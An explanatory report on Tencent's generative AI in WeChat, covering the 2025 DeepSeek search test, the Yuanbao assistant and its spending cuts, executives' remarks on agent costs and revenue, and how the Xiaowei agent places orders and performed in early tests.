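# Generative AI in WeChat: DeepSeek search, Yuanbao and the Xiaowei agent

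## How did DeepSeek and Yuanbao enter WeChat?

WeChat is a messaging, payment and services app owned by Tencent, an internet and games company in the southern Chinese city of Shenzhen. It is the most used app in China. People use it to chat, pay in shops, read the news and order dinner, often without opening another app. Since February 2025 Tencent has been adding generative AI to WeChat, software that writes an answer instead of returning a list of pages as a search engine would. Tencent first added search answers from a model by the startup DeepSeek, and then Yuanbao, an assistant that users can message like a friend. Since June 2026 it has also been testing Xiaowei, an agent that carries out tasks inside the app.

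The app has two versions, Weixin for users in mainland China and WeChat for users abroad. Malay Mail's *Tencent's Weixin app launches DeepSeek search testing* (2025), a Reuters report, makes clear that DeepSeek arrived only in Weixin, though many English-language reports call both versions "WeChat". Tencent counts the two together. Its filing for the third quarter of 2026, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), put their combined monthly active accounts at 1.449 billion, 2% more than a year earlier. That figure is an upper limit on how many people the AI features could reach and doesn't measure how many use them.

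WeChat's official accounts are pages where companies, media and individual writers publish articles to subscribers. Cheyenne Dong, writing for the technology site TechNode, compared them to Facebook's fan pages and noted that mainstream search engines such as Baidu cannot directly reach their content. Mini programs are small apps that run inside WeChat, so users can order food or hail a taxi without installing another app. Moments is the feed where people share posts with their friends, and Video Channels is the section for short videos. Tencent often starts changes to these features with a grey test, a release to selected users before any general launch. English reports also call this a "grey-box test" or "beta test".

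### The DeepSeek search test

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering). R1 compared well with the leading American models and, by DeepSeek's account, cost far less to train. TechNode noted that DeepSeek also published R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download the model, run it on their own machines and build products on it for free.

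Tencent confirmed on 16 February 2025 that Weixin had begun a grey test, or limited trial, of DeepSeek's R1 in its search function. According to China Daily's *Multiple sectors adopt DeepSeek integration to harness AI empowerment* (2025), selected users could question the model free of charge, and its answers would draw on official accounts, other Weixin content and the wider web. Smaller, weaker versions of R1 were also in circulation, but these users got what Tencent called the full version, which has 671 billion parameters (the internal numbers adjusted during training).

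When users in the test tapped the search bar at the top of the home screen, they saw an "AI Search" entry that other users did not have. The Chinese site 见实 tried the feature on 17 February and found that it used "quick answer" mode by default, and that one more tap switched it to "deep thinking".

A language model on its own can draw only on its training text, so a search product of this kind first retrieves relevant pages and then gives the model their text along with the question. In its trial, 见实 asked for the date of its own 2025 conference, which was presumably too recent to be in R1's training data. R1 answered correctly and also advised reserving a seat soon.

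The AI response was longer than an ordinary search result. In "deep thinking" mode, the user saw the model's reasoning before the answer. The results included recommended posts from official accounts and citations of web pages, and the user could ask further questions at the bottom, according to Shenzhen Daily's *WeChat tests DeepSeek-R1 model integration for enhanced AI search* (2025). The user could also forward the answer to a friend, post it to Moments, or press a separate button to return to the normal list of results.

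Most of the material came from inside the app. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Tencent, Baidu Look to Capitalize on DeepSeek’s Stunning Rise*, reported from one tester's screenshots that the responses rested mainly on articles in official accounts. This was Tencent's real advantage. Any company could run R1, but few could feed it those articles. (Tencent said that the search used only public content and left out private chats and Moments posts.)

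Accounts differ on which model wrote which answers. Liu and Ding described R1 as available in both the quick and "deep thinking" modes. 鍾, a reporter for the financial site Anue, connected it only with "deep thinking", and the feature worked that way when 见实 tried it. It seems likelier that R1 was used only for "deep thinking", because Tencent said that AI search still used Hunyuan, its own family of language models, alongside R1, and a quick mode is the natural place for a model that does not reason at length.

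The accounts also differ on speed, and much more widely. The tester whose screenshots Liu and Ding used got an answer in four to five seconds. On 17 February, 见实 got "server busy" messages and only one complete answer in nearly three hours. The following evening, R1 took about three minutes to answer, with pauses, in a trial that 鍾 reported from the business daily Yicai. The obvious explanation is heavy demand, since Tencent was by then saying that enthusiasm had far exceeded its expectations and that computing resources were tight.

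### Why Tencent used a rival's model

Tencent had its own language model, Hunyuan, and was competing with DeepSeek for the same users. Reuters called the move notable because it brought an outside company's AI into Tencent's most important product while Chinese technology firms were fighting over who had the best model. Dao Insights, a publication on Chinese marketing, wrote that Tencent had introduced Hunyuan to WeChat the year before "with underwhelming results". Asked about Hunyuan, Tencent said it wanted to provide the best AI experience.

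Zheng (2025) reported in *Tencent's Stock Hits Four-Year High After DeepSeek Trial in WeChat Begins* that Tencent told Yicai it had not cooperated with DeepSeek in any way. It had deployed the open model, much as its cloud business had already done for customers. The licence let Tencent do this without paying a fee and left it free to swap the model for another, so it depended on DeepSeek less than the headlines implied. However, Tencent had to find the computing power itself, and this caused trouble during the test.

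Other Chinese companies were adopting DeepSeek too. Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, announced on the same Sunday that it would add DeepSeek to its search, and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and ByteDance had already deployed R1. By 14 February, 98 companies listed on the mainland stock exchanges had announced that they were adopting DeepSeek's models, according to a count in 见实. Given this wide adoption, Tencent's use of R1 is less surprising than how quickly it added the model to WeChat, an app it normally changes with caution. Tencent also continued its own research. On 17 February it began testing a Hunyuan reasoning model in the separate Yuanbao app, where selected users could choose between that model and DeepSeek, according to an AFP report in Fortune.

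Tencent's shares rose about 8% on the news, to as much as HK$512 on Monday 17 February, their highest since July 2021, then lost half of that gain. They closed nearly 4% higher at HK$493.60 while the Hong Kong index slipped by 0.02%, according to The Standard's *Tencent shares surge as DeepSeek joins WeChat*, so the general market does not explain the rise. The shares had already gained more than 70% over the previous year, helped by strong game releases. The day's rise reflected investors' hopes for AI in WeChat, since hardly anyone had been able to use it yet.

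### What became of the search feature

Tencent gave no date for a general launch and said it would depend on the test and user feedback. It first responded to the shortage of computing power by directing some users outside the test to its Yuanbao app. When they opened WeChat's search, they found an invitation to download Yuanbao and try DeepSeek-R1 there, as 鍾 reported on 18 February. Yuanbao had offered R1 since 13 February and drew on both WeChat's search and Sogou, another Tencent search engine, so these users got much the same model and articles as those in the test.

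The later history of the DeepSeek option is hard to trace. In its results release for the third quarter of 2025, *Solid Revenue Growth with Continued Operating Leverage*, Tencent wrote that it had improved Weixin's AI features to provide new services and to promote Yuanbao, "with encouraging results". A year later, the product highlights in its quarterly filing covered Xiaowei and Hy4, the newest of the Hunyuan models, but left out DeepSeek search.

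That omission does not prove that Tencent withdrew the feature, but it is consistent with Tencent having largely lost its original reason for using R1. In February 2025 the company needed a reasoning model that people wanted to use, and DeepSeek offered one for free. By November 2026 Tencent ranked Hy4 among the best models in China and had launched an AI search under the Yuanbao name that other internet companies could pay to use or build on.

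### Yuanbao as a contact

The name Yuanbao refers to both a separate app and a contact inside WeChat. Tencent launched the app in May 2024 on its Hunyuan model. By then, Baidu's chatbot already had 200 million users and ByteDance's Doubao had 26 million a month, according to figures Dong gave at the launch. To compete, Tencent offered direct access to WeChat content. The contact appears in the user's chat list alongside friends and colleagues and doesn't require a second app.

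DeepSeek's R1 model gave the separate Yuanbao app its first real success. After Tencent added the model, Yuanbao reached the top of Apple's App Store in China, ahead of DeepSeek's own app. DeepSeek's servers were so busy that users looked for the same model elsewhere. tech360.tv's *Tencent Expands Yuanbao AI Assistant in WeChat, Enhancing User Experience* (2025) attributed Yuanbao's gain to Tencent's greater computing power.

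The same report, from 27 March 2025, described tests of Yuanbao as a contact inside WeChat. The contact was then called Red Envelope Assistant, after the small cash gifts that WeChat users send each other. Users could pin it to the top of their chats and share it. It responded to typed questions, images and files, and summarised web links and articles from official accounts.

Tencent added Yuanbao to WeChat as a contact, under its own name, in April 2025. Users can forward it a long article from an official account, as they might to a friend, and get a summary back in the chat. They can also send a photo or document and ask what it contains. The main convenience is that they no longer have to copy text out of WeChat and paste it into another app. This saves a good deal of trouble with articles in official accounts, which outside search engines mostly cannot reach.

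Tencent then made the assistant available outside its own chat window. According to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*, executives on the company's earnings call for the third quarter of 2025 described Yuanbao summarising content and answering questions in Video Channels and official accounts, and promised more such features. Users can also ask it questions by writing "@Yuanbao" in a comment section. Other readers can see the answers there, unlike those in a user's private chat with the Yuanbao contact.

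Reminders followed in December 2025. Until then Yuanbao had only replied to messages, but it can send a reminder later without a new prompt. In May 2026 Tencent added summaries of forwarded chat records. Users can select messages from a conversation, such as a long group chat, and forward them as a bundle for Yuanbao to summarize.

Yuanbao only reads and replies to what it receives, or writes at a set time. It does not order dinner or book taxis, tasks Tencent has since given to Xiaowei.

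### The giveaway and the cut in spending

In early 2026 Tencent tried to make the separate Yuanbao app popular by paying people to use it. On 25 January it announced that it would give away one billion yuan (about $140 million) in cash red envelopes over the Lunar New Year. Jessie Wu reported for TechNode that Tencent distributed the money through the Yuanbao app from 1 February. The giveaway was therefore not aimed at people who used Yuanbao only as a WeChat contact.

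The giveaway was also meant to bring people to Yuanbao Groups, a feature that Tencent had just begun beta testing. These are group chats in the Yuanbao app that include the assistant. Members can ask it questions, have it summarise the conversation or set reminders, share screens and hold online meetings. They can invite friends from WeChat or QQ, Tencent's other messaging service, with a link or a group number. Wu saw the groups partly as a place to try out ideas that Tencent could later build into WeChat. The timing partly supports her view, since Yuanbao Groups had chat summaries in January and the WeChat contact got them in May, but reminders reached WeChat first.

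Yuanbao had about 32 million monthly users in September 2025. The giveaway raised that number, but later in 2026 it fell back to just over 40 million. If the two counts measure the same thing, Yuanbao had a net gain of perhaps eight million users, at a cost of one billion yuan in prizes alone. Some of those users might have joined without the giveaway.

Both figures appear to cover only the separate app. They do not show how many people use Yuanbao inside WeChat, and neither do Tencent's regular statistics. The table of operating figures in its November 2026 filing lists WeChat and QQ accounts and paying subscribers, but not Yuanbao, either as an app or as a WeChat contact. The contact may well reach more people than the app does, but it is also possible that most WeChat users have never sent it a message.

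Martin Lau, Tencent's president, said on the earnings call of 18 November 2026 that Yuanbao had been less successful than the company expected and that Tencent had cut its spending on it substantially. The remark appears in much the same form in TechNode's *Tencent cuts Yuanbao spending after AI app falls short of expectations* (2026), in the Chinese commentary by 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, and in *腾讯总裁刘炽平：元宝没达到最初预期* (2026) on the financial portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). None gives the target that Yuanbao missed. TechNode took him to be speaking of the app, which is the natural reading because the advertising and the red envelopes went to the app, so his remark is weak evidence about how the Yuanbao contact inside WeChat has done.

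Tencent's accounts are consistent with what he said but don't quite confirm it. According to 卫夕指北, sales and marketing spending grew 44% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, when the giveaway took place, 26% in the second and 6% in the third. But Tencent does not report Yuanbao's costs separately. It groups Yuanbao with its Hunyuan models, Xiaowei and two tools for work and programming. The loss on the whole group grew from 8.8 billion yuan to 15.2 billion over the same three quarters, as Tencent spent less on Yuanbao but much more on AI overall. Lau also expected that Xiaowei, even if opened to all 1.4 billion WeChat users, would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao had early in the year.

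Tencent has kept Yuanbao but given it a smaller role. Lau said the aim had shifted from gaining users to improving what the assistant can do, and cited the new AI search as an example. In late October Wang Huixing, the chief technology officer of Tencent's cloud business, had described Yuanbao's future as a personal assistant for specialist fields. According to TechNode's account after the call, Yuanbao is for consumers who want information and advice, a product named WorkBuddy handles office tasks, and Xiaowei is the assistant that operates within WeChat.

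## What have Tencent's executives said about agents in WeChat?

Tencent's executives described an agent for WeChat about seven months before any user could try one. They first discussed what it might do for users, but later had to spend more time on its cost and who would pay for it.

### The blueprint of November 2025

On the earnings call of 13 November 2025, an analyst asked what an agent could do for WeChat users, especially when shopping. Lau described an "ideal blueprint" in which WeChat would eventually launch an agent that could do many tasks for users inside the app, according to the AI-assisted translation published as Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2025).

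He based his argument on what WeChat already contains. An agent could learn what people need and intend from data on their messages and social ties. Official accounts and Video Channels supply content, and mini programs cover most of what people do online. WeChat also has shops and a payment system that settles purchases almost at once. An agent with access to all of this could work out what a user wants and then do it. For instance, someone who had just arranged a dinner with friends could ask it to find a restaurant that suited the group, book a table and pay. A chatbot in a separate app would not have access to the conversation or a way to pay.

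Lau's argument is stronger on carrying out tasks than on understanding users. Mini programs and payment already worked, but learning from private chats depends on whether Tencent is allowed to use them and whether users would accept this. Even carrying out tasks requires other companies to cooperate, because they own many of the mini programs.

Lau added that the work was at a very early stage. Tencent was trying out AI functions in WeChat through Yuanbao, improving search, and starting on agents for particular fields, none of which it had launched. It would combine them later. *Tencent's Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains* (Zhang and Zheng, 2025) gave choosing products and handling after-sales messages as examples of what management hoped to automate.

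On Tencent's call that day, Pony Ma, the company's chairman and chief executive, said that work on agents in Weixin would "gain further traction" as Hunyuan, Tencent's main language model, improved. Xiaowei has depended less on Hunyuan than he suggested, since it runs mainly on WeLM, a smaller model built by WeChat's own team.

Analysts were more worried about spending. Tencent's capital expenditure had fallen 24% in a year, to 13 billion yuan, and one analyst asked whether Tencent might lose the market for AI apps to companies with better models or bigger budgets. Lau said Tencent had enough GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) for its own needs, and that no Chinese company had a decisively better model. He attributed the lower spending to chip supply and denied any change of strategy.

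That answer was soon out of date. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to its quarterly filing. Over the same year, it went from 102.4 billion yuan of net cash to 13.7 billion of net debt. Chip supply may explain part of the increase, but Tencent ended up spending much as the sceptical analyst had thought it should.

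### Mini programs and the fear of being bypassed

On Tencent's call of 18 March 2026, Lau said the company was building agents to act for users within Weixin, "especially mini programs". Agents that operate a person's computer were popular in China at the time. Lau took the excitement about them as proof that people wanted such help and as a warning about the risks of "unleashing unsupervised AI". He wanted an agent that would be useful to the general public as well as to early adopters. He said it would increase the use of WeChat's services and that revenue would follow naturally.

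Shortly before the call, Ma said that "lobsters", a nickname for the fashionable new agents, could bring AI into many more settings than a chatbot and had given Tencent ideas for WeChat. But mini programs have always been decentralised, with each company running its own and dealing with its own customers. According to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2026), Ma said that these service providers particularly feared being cut out. They wanted the traffic an agent could bring, but did not want to become merely services for it to call.

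If an agent orders a coffee, the customer deals with WeChat rather than the café, and may never open the café's mini program or see its other drinks and membership offer. In response to this concern, Ma said that Tencent would have to combine centralised and decentralised design, and that this would take patience.

Tencent's actions since then have leaned towards centralisation. *小微灰度的第130天*, a commentary of 28 October 2026 on the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), quotes the condition that WeChat's AI cannot recommend or call mini programs that have not completed the connection. A company can still decline to connect, but it will lose more business as more customers order through the agent.

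According to 卫夕指北, WeChat head Allen Zhang said ten years ago that WeChat would not build a mini program store with categories or rankings. In October 2026 Tencent redesigned the mini program page with separate sections for games, short dramas, local services and AI services. The redesign is separate from the agent, but it suggests that Tencent no longer treats Zhang's rule as binding.

### Doubts about returns

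In March Lau also said that Tencent had spent 18 billion yuan on Hunyuan and Yuanbao in 2025, 7 billion of it in the fourth quarter. It planned to more than double its spending on these and other new AI products in 2026, and to pay for this from the growing earnings of its older businesses.

Analysts wanted to know when Tencent would earn back its investment. John Lo, the chief financial officer, conceded that revenue might grow faster than profit. James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, argued that investment comes first and income later. Management pointed to Tencent's cloud business, which lost money for years, broke even in 2024 and made an adjusted operating profit of 5 billion yuan in 2025. The comparison suits AI tools for companies better than an agent in WeChat, because cloud customers pay for what they use. Tencent wants all of WeChat's users to have Xiaowei, so most of the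 agent's income will probably have to come from merchants or advertisers.

Ma sounded less confident in May, when he compared Tencent's AI effort to a leaking boat. That quarter, management expected agents to affect e-commerce companies more.

On the August call Kenneth Fong, an analyst at UBS, asked whether users might like the agent so much that they stopped looking at advertisements. Someone who asks an agent to order lunch scrolls past fewer of them. Marketing services, which are mostly advertising, brought in 43 billion yuan in the third quarter, or 21% of Tencent's revenue. Management also said in August that Xiaowei would cost less than Tencent had put into Yuanbao over the past year.

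### Weaker than Muse, on purpose

On the call of 18 November 2026, Fong compared Xiaowei with Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Lau agreed that Xiaowei was less powerful and said that this was intentional. He argued that many agents are open only to a small number of paying users, while Tencent wants one that all 1.4 billion people on WeChat can use. The company would therefore start with a small, cheap model and add abilities as computing became more efficient.

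Lau said in March, before Xiaowei was out and anyone could compare it with Muse, that he wanted an agent for the general public and worried about unsupervised AI. That makes it less likely that Tencent is calling Xiaowei's limits deliberate just to excuse a weaker product, though it has an obvious reason to do so. 卫夕指北 also found the approach typical of WeChat, which tends to reach everyone first and improve the product afterwards, though he would have liked Xiaowei to be bolder. Xiaowei is still behind Muse. *小微能成为中国的Muse吗？* ("Can Xiaowei become China's Muse?"), a late September commentary in 钛媒体, concluded that it had potential but had yet to use it.

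Reports differ on when Xiaowei might catch up with Muse, so the timing is less certain than the headlines suggest. 卫夕指北 reports that Lau gave it a year or 18 months, which would mean between November 2027 and May 2028. In 钛媒体's report of the call, he says only that it will happen "at some point". It is also unclear whether he meant Muse as it is now or as it will be by then, and Meta will probably keep improving it.

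Lau said that Xiaowei needs more connections to services in WeChat and that these take time. Tencent does not fully control how long they take, because the owners of mini programs have to do part of the work.

On 16 November the US Commerce Department began to require licences for overseas data centres that offer Chinese companies large amounts of advanced computing power. Lau said this would hurt training and the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. Xiaowei may be less affected because it depends on WeLM, but the rule could still delay any larger model Tencent wants to use for harder tasks.

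### What it would cost to serve everyone

Mitchell said that Tencent could now run a trained model very efficiently on a surprisingly limited number of Chinese chips. The forecast about cost therefore depends less on the American rule than the forecast about Muse does.

Lau compared the quarterly cost of running Xiaowei for everyone with Yuanbao's cost in early 2026, but he gave no amount in yuan. All of Tencent's new AI products together lost 8.8 billion yuan in the first quarter, which is a rough ceiling for Yuanbao's cost. If Yuanbao cost no more than that, Lau was promising to serve 1.4 billion people for at most about 6 yuan each per quarter, or less than a dollar.

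This is plausible for a small model that most people use lightly. Lau also expects to move some of the processing onto users' phones, which would save Tencent more. But his comparison is generous, because Tencent was giving away cash to promote Yuanbao in early 2026, the period he chose.

His two forecasts are also in some tension. If Tencent uses a gain in computing efficiency to give Xiaowei a more capable model and catch up with Muse, it can't use the same gain to make each request cheaper. A more capable agent would presumably also attract more use, which would raise the total cost. Both forecasts could come true if efficiency improves fast enough, but the low cost of today's Xiaowei is weak evidence of what a version as strong as Muse would cost.

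### Who would pay

On the November call, Lau named fees for matches between agents as a new source of income. Merchants and service providers would pay these fees. For example, if a user asked Xiaowei for a coffee, Xiaowei would arrange the order with a coffee chain's agent, and Tencent would charge the chain for the introduction. 卫夕指北 calls this the commission of the agent era.

For now it is more an idea than a plan, because Lau gave neither a rate nor a starting date in the remarks 卫夕指北 quotes. It would partly answer Fong's question from August, because Tencent would earn money from a purchase even if the buyer had seen no advertisement.

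Merchants already feared being cut out, a concern Ma promised in March to take into account. A fee would give them a second reason to worry, because they would also be paying the company that stands between them and their customers. *微信 agent，到底能不能帮腾讯赚钱？*, a July commentary from 钛媒体 on whether the agent can earn Tencent money, had already described WeChat as torn between charging merchants and staying neutral. If Tencent earns a fee from one café but not from the café next door, users will want to know why Xiaowei recommended the first.

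Lau also said that WeChat's various sources of income add up to several hundred billion yuan a year, and that another 10% or 20% would be very considerable. He expected Tencent to see this "very clearly" within 6 to 12 months (between May and November 2027). If the total were 300 billion yuan, an extra 10% to 20% would be 30 to 60 billion a year.

Lau was describing what growth of 10–20% would mean, not forecasting it. He was firmer about the date by which Tencent expects to know. Even then, outsiders may find the gain hard to check, because Tencent reports revenue for value-added services, marketing services, and fintech and business services, but not for WeChat as a whole. Any advertising income lost to the agent would also reduce the gain.

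### The losses so far

Tencent's adjusted operating profit for the third quarter was 68.1 billion yuan. Without its new AI products it would have been 83.3 billion, so those products lost 15.2 billion. Tencent reports the loss as one figure for the whole group, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of it came from Xiaowei.

Some hints suggest that running Xiaowei accounts for a small part of what Tencent spends on new AI products. 卫夕指北 calculated that these products reduced gross profit, which is what remains after the direct costs of providing a service, by only about 2 billion yuan. Most of the rest went on research and development, where Tencent's spending rose 42% in a year to 32.4 billion yuan. This only weakly supports Lau's claim that Xiaowei is cheap to run, because income from WorkBuddy offsets some of the running costs in the 2 billion yuan figure. Tencent's filing also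 lists AI work in WeChat among the reasons for higher research spending, so Xiaowei may still have been expensive to develop.

The losses have grown every quarter and total about 34.5 billion yuan for the first nine months, including 10.5 billion in the second quarter. These figures are net of any revenue, so actual spending was higher, and Tencent is well on its way to the doubling that Lau announced in March.

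His plan to pay for it from the growth of the older businesses has worked less well. Without new AI products, adjusted operating profit in the third quarter would have risen 8% from a year earlier, or by roughly 6 billion yuan. Total adjusted operating profit instead fell 6%, which implies that AI losses rose by nearly 11 billion yuan. In March, Lo had warned only that profit might grow more slowly than revenue.

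Dolphin Research, an investment research firm, summed up the quarter as spending more and earning less. Its commentary, 东方财富网's *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？*, called this the first year-on-year fall in profit in four years and asked how long Tencent would go on paying its tuition fees for AI. (Profit attributable to shareholders, before Tencent's adjustments, still rose 0.8%, helped by larger investment gains.)

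Mitchell responded to such worries by saying that prepayments for computing power had been unusually high in the second and third quarters and would now fall, because Tencent had signed the long-term contracts it wanted. Tencent is also selling more of its computing power to outside customers. In August, management had said it could resell capacity at a gain of more than 30% but would not do so.

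Both steps should help Tencent's cash position but do little about research costs, which its managers show no sign of wanting to cut. Earlier in November they had told staff that embracing AI was a matter of life and death, according to the Chinese commentary *腾讯不佛了*.

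## How does the Xiaowei agent work, and how well?

Users open Xiaowei by tapping an icon of two small blinking eyes at the top left of WeChat's main screen, or by swiping right. They can also open it inside a chat, in an official account's article, or from the menu that appears when they select a message or file. Xiaowei can then use what is on the screen as context, whereas users have to forward material to the Yuanbao contact.

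Users can type or speak their requests, and speech is the default. 卫夕指北, in *微信6年来最大改版* ("WeChat's biggest redesign in six years"), described a day of using Xiaowei in June. The "hold to talk" button came back each time he returned, even if he had last used the keyboard, and Xiaowei read its answers aloud by default. He found speaking so easy that he asked many questions, though he admitted that it is poorly suited to offices. ChatGPT and Doubao let users keep several conversations, but Xiaowei put all his requests into one, which is simpler for people new to AI. If Xiaowei has to run several long tasks at once, however, he expects their updates to get lost among the other messages.

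Most of Xiaowei's answers come from WeLM, the WeChat team's model, and some come from DeepSeek, according to *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *微信AI助手“小微”来了* (2026) from the business site Caijing (财经网). Neither article explains which requests go to DeepSeek. Caijing reports that WeLM can take in 128,000 tokens at once, or roughly 90,000 to 100,000 Chinese characters, enough for a short book.

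WeLM's current size is unclear. Some people in the industry call it small because its developers' blog gave its size as 258 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek's R1. 卫夕指北 pointed out that the figure dates from January and that it described a model already out of date. Lau's remark in November that Tencent was starting with a small, cheap model suggests that the current version is still fairly small.

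### How mini programs join

Xiaowei needs only WeChat's own functions for some tasks, such as changing a setting or calling a friend, but it needs mini programs for food, taxis and most other services. On 8 June 2026, about twelve days before news of the test came out, Tencent published guidelines that gave mini program owners two ways to join.

In automatic mode, the owner lets WeChat's platform read the mini program's source code and does no extra development, which suits a small company with no programmers to spare. In development mode, the owner builds the connection, choosing which functions the AI can call and designing the cards that show users the results. This takes more work but gives the owner more control over what users see. Xiaowei cannot call a mini program whose owner has chosen neither mode.

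If an owner picks development mode, they package each service as what Tencent calls a SKILL. According to *mp-skills*, a guide from CloudBase, Tencent's cloud service for developers, a SKILL contains a written description of the business, a list of functions the AI may call, and the code that carries them out. The language model uses the description to match a request to a function. On 9 June Tencent Cloud offered developers three ready-made templates, for keeping a to-do list, taking a number in a shop's queue and ordering drinks.

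Several large companies joined at once. China Economic Review's *WeChat to integrate AI agent for food delivery, ride hailing apps* (2026) names the delivery company Meituan, the ride-hailing company Didi, and the travel sites Trip.com and Tongcheng. Cheng (2026), in *WeChat opens AI ecosystem to developers*, adds the online retailer JD, KFC China and the fashion marketplace Poizon. Trip.com had a working connection by 10 June, but JD was still describing plans for one. Cheng also noted that every request costs money to process, and that it was unclear whether WeChat, the mini program operators or the merchants would pay.

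### One order, from request to payment

Tencent's developer documentation from June works through an order for a latte with less sugar from a named shop. That is simpler than a request for a coffee under 30 yuan, not too sweet, to pick up nearby. The documentation describes how a connection built in development mode should behave, and Tencent wrote it before the test was public.

The request first goes to Tencent's servers, where the language model loads the coffee shop's SKILL and selects the function that prepares an order. The user's phone downloads the code for that function and runs it in a closed environment, separate from the ordinary mini program. The code identifies the user through WeChat's login and sends the shop's server a request to create the order. Once the order details come back, the model sends the phone a command to show them on a card.

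At this point the user has not ordered anything that costs money. They check the card and tap "confirm payment". The tap reaches the model as a new message, and the model calls a second function, which gets the payment details from the shop and opens the WeChat Pay screen. The user has to pay there, which is their second action since making the request. The phone then checks with the shop that the payment went through and shows a second card with the result.

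For the coffee in the example, the agent would also have to turn "not too sweet" into a sugar setting. Tencent Cloud's template for drinks has a step for choosing such options, after the search and before the delivery address. The agent would use the price limit to narrow the search. For a pickup, it would need a nearby branch instead of an address, and KFC China planned to have the system find one automatically.

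When a user orders coffee without naming a chain, Xiaowei has to choose among the mini programs that have joined. The documentation doesn't cover this case because the user in its example has already named the shop. 卫夕指北 could only advise the mini programs' owners to read the guidelines and write good descriptions.

Tencent changed the payment step within a month. According to its developer change log, from 3 July the functions that the model calls can no longer open the payment screen. Payment must now start from a card or from a page of the mini program. The same rule covers 19 other actions, including choosing an address, scanning a code and making a phone call.

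Tencent gave no reason in the log. The change stops code started by the model from reaching these sensitive actions unless the user has something on the screen to look at. It will also send more customers through the merchant's own pages, which should please the companies that feared being cut out. On the same day, Tencent also let developers specify which function runs next, so that a coffee chain, for example, doesn't have to rely on the model to get the order of steps right.

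### What worked in the June tests

The closest thing to the coffee order in the released test was an order for milk tea. *Chinese Super App WeChat Starts Testing AI Assistant for Ordering Takeout* (Zheng, 2026) reports that a Yicai reporter gave Xiaowei the shop, drink, sugar level and temperature. After about a minute, Xiaowei produced a link to the right drink with the right amount of sugar, and the reporter only had to confirm the payment. The task was easy because the reporter had already made every choice. Someone who knows the shop's mini program could probably have ordered about as quickly by hand.

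Xiaowei did less when Caijing's reporter made vaguer requests. When he asked it to order a takeaway, it opened Meituan's mini program and left the rest to him. When he asked for a taxi, it opened Didi's and filled in the pickup point, but he had to enter the destination. This saves users from looking for the right mini program, but it helps much less than placing the order would.

The two reports are consistent, because Caijing's reporter never told Xiaowei what he wanted to eat. Still, Meituan and Didi were among the first partners, so the partner list was a poor guide to how much Xiaowei could do with a company's service in June.

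卫夕指北 noticed something similar. The guidelines had led him to expect cards inside Xiaowei, but it handled many mini programs by reading the screen, and for cinema tickets he had to open the mini program and finish the purchase himself. He thought Tencent was being tactful towards wary merchants. Another possible explanation is that developers had had the guidelines for only 16 days, and many had probably not finished their cards. He also found Xiaowei rather slow to open mini programs.

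Xiaowei did better with WeChat's own functions. When Caijing's reporter asked it to message a contact, it wrote the text and showed a card, and he had to tap to send the message. He then asked it to send a 9.9-yuan red envelope to the first person pinned in his chat list. Xiaowei again prepared a card, but he had to check the details, confirm and type his payment password himself.

Six days earlier, Zheng had listed sending messages among the things Xiaowei could not do, although Tencent's customer service had already told Beijing News (新京报) on 20 June that it could. The two reporters may have had different versions, which is common in a grey test.

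Xiaowei seems to have been good at summaries. When the Yicai reporter asked for the newspaper's main stories of the day, it picked widely read articles and sorted them under headings such as the stock market and entertainment. It could not deliver such a digest at a fixed time every day. For the Caijing reporter, Xiaowei summarised two days of posts in Moments and worked out which official accounts he read most often. It could not search or summarise his chats from its main screen, but it could summarise a chat if he opened it and called up Xiaowei there.

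The most impressive result came when 卫夕指北 asked how much he had spent on transport in the past month. Within five seconds, Xiaowei gave a total of more than 4,000 yuan. It had correctly included over 3,000 yuan paid to a car repair chain to replace tyres that had burst on two consecutive days. He was sure the total was wrong until he checked, because he remembered paying only for parking and tolls. To work it out by hand, he would have had to go through his payment records one by one.

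Xiaowei can also write small programs, which WeChat calls small tools. Caijing's reporter asked for an account book and could soon record his daily spending in it. 卫夕指北 made a file reader in a few minutes, without the registration and installation that a normal mini program requires. He then asked for a tool to turn a podcast link into a transcript. Xiaowei appeared to build it, but it did not work because small tools cannot use AI themselves. In June, small tools also could not connect to mini programs or WeChat Pay, and users could not share them.

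Xiaowei could suggest comments on a video but not post them, so a Caijing reporter had to copy one in himself. 卫夕指北 thought Xiaowei's memory of earlier conversations was mediocre.

All these trials took place within about ten days of the launch, and the testers mostly tried each task once. They are good evidence of what Xiaowei could do in June, but they provide little information about how often it fails and don't establish whether people want the help. Fu Weigang, head of the SIFL Institute, told Cheng before the test that users were still wary of letting AI decide for them, and that many automated functions had yet to prove useful without promotional prices.

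### Writing posts and talking to other assistants

In August Tencent began to test Xiaowei in the social parts of WeChat. TechNode's *WeChat tests AI-assisted writing and comments in Moments* (2026) described an "AI Writing" button on the screen where users compose a post, and another feature that generates comments. Both were being tested with a limited group of users.

Xiaowei could already draft replies in chats, which had made 卫夕指北 uneasy in June. He imagined a young couple flirting on WeChat with lines from Xiaowei, though he noted that people used to look up love letters on search engines. But he rejected automatic likes in Moments, because a like means only that a friend has seen the post. Much the same objection applies to AI comments, although the user presumably still decides whether to post them.

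In "Xiaowei AI Social", which TechNode reported on 8 September, one user's Xiaowei contacts a friend's Xiaowei, and the two agents hold the first part of the conversation themselves. They might arrange a meal, compare schedules or find out whether the friend is interested. The users give permission and make the key decisions.

This could save time when six people are trying to agree on an evening for dinner. It could also be awkward, because if an assistant turns down an invitation, the friend may not know whether a person ever saw it. How easily this happens depends on what Tencent counts as a key decision. TechNode described the feature as an internal test with no release date. A day later, Gizchina's *WeChat iOS newest Official Version Released With New Features* (2026) also called it an internal test, while Xiaowei itself was rolling out to more iPhone users in stages.

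### A long test and 30 million daily users

Tencent's customer service confirmed the grey test on 20 June. Caijing reported that some users had found the eyes on their main screen by the next day. WeChat made its own announcement on 22 June. According to a post on the portal Sina, users could not apply to join and had to wait for Tencent to select them.

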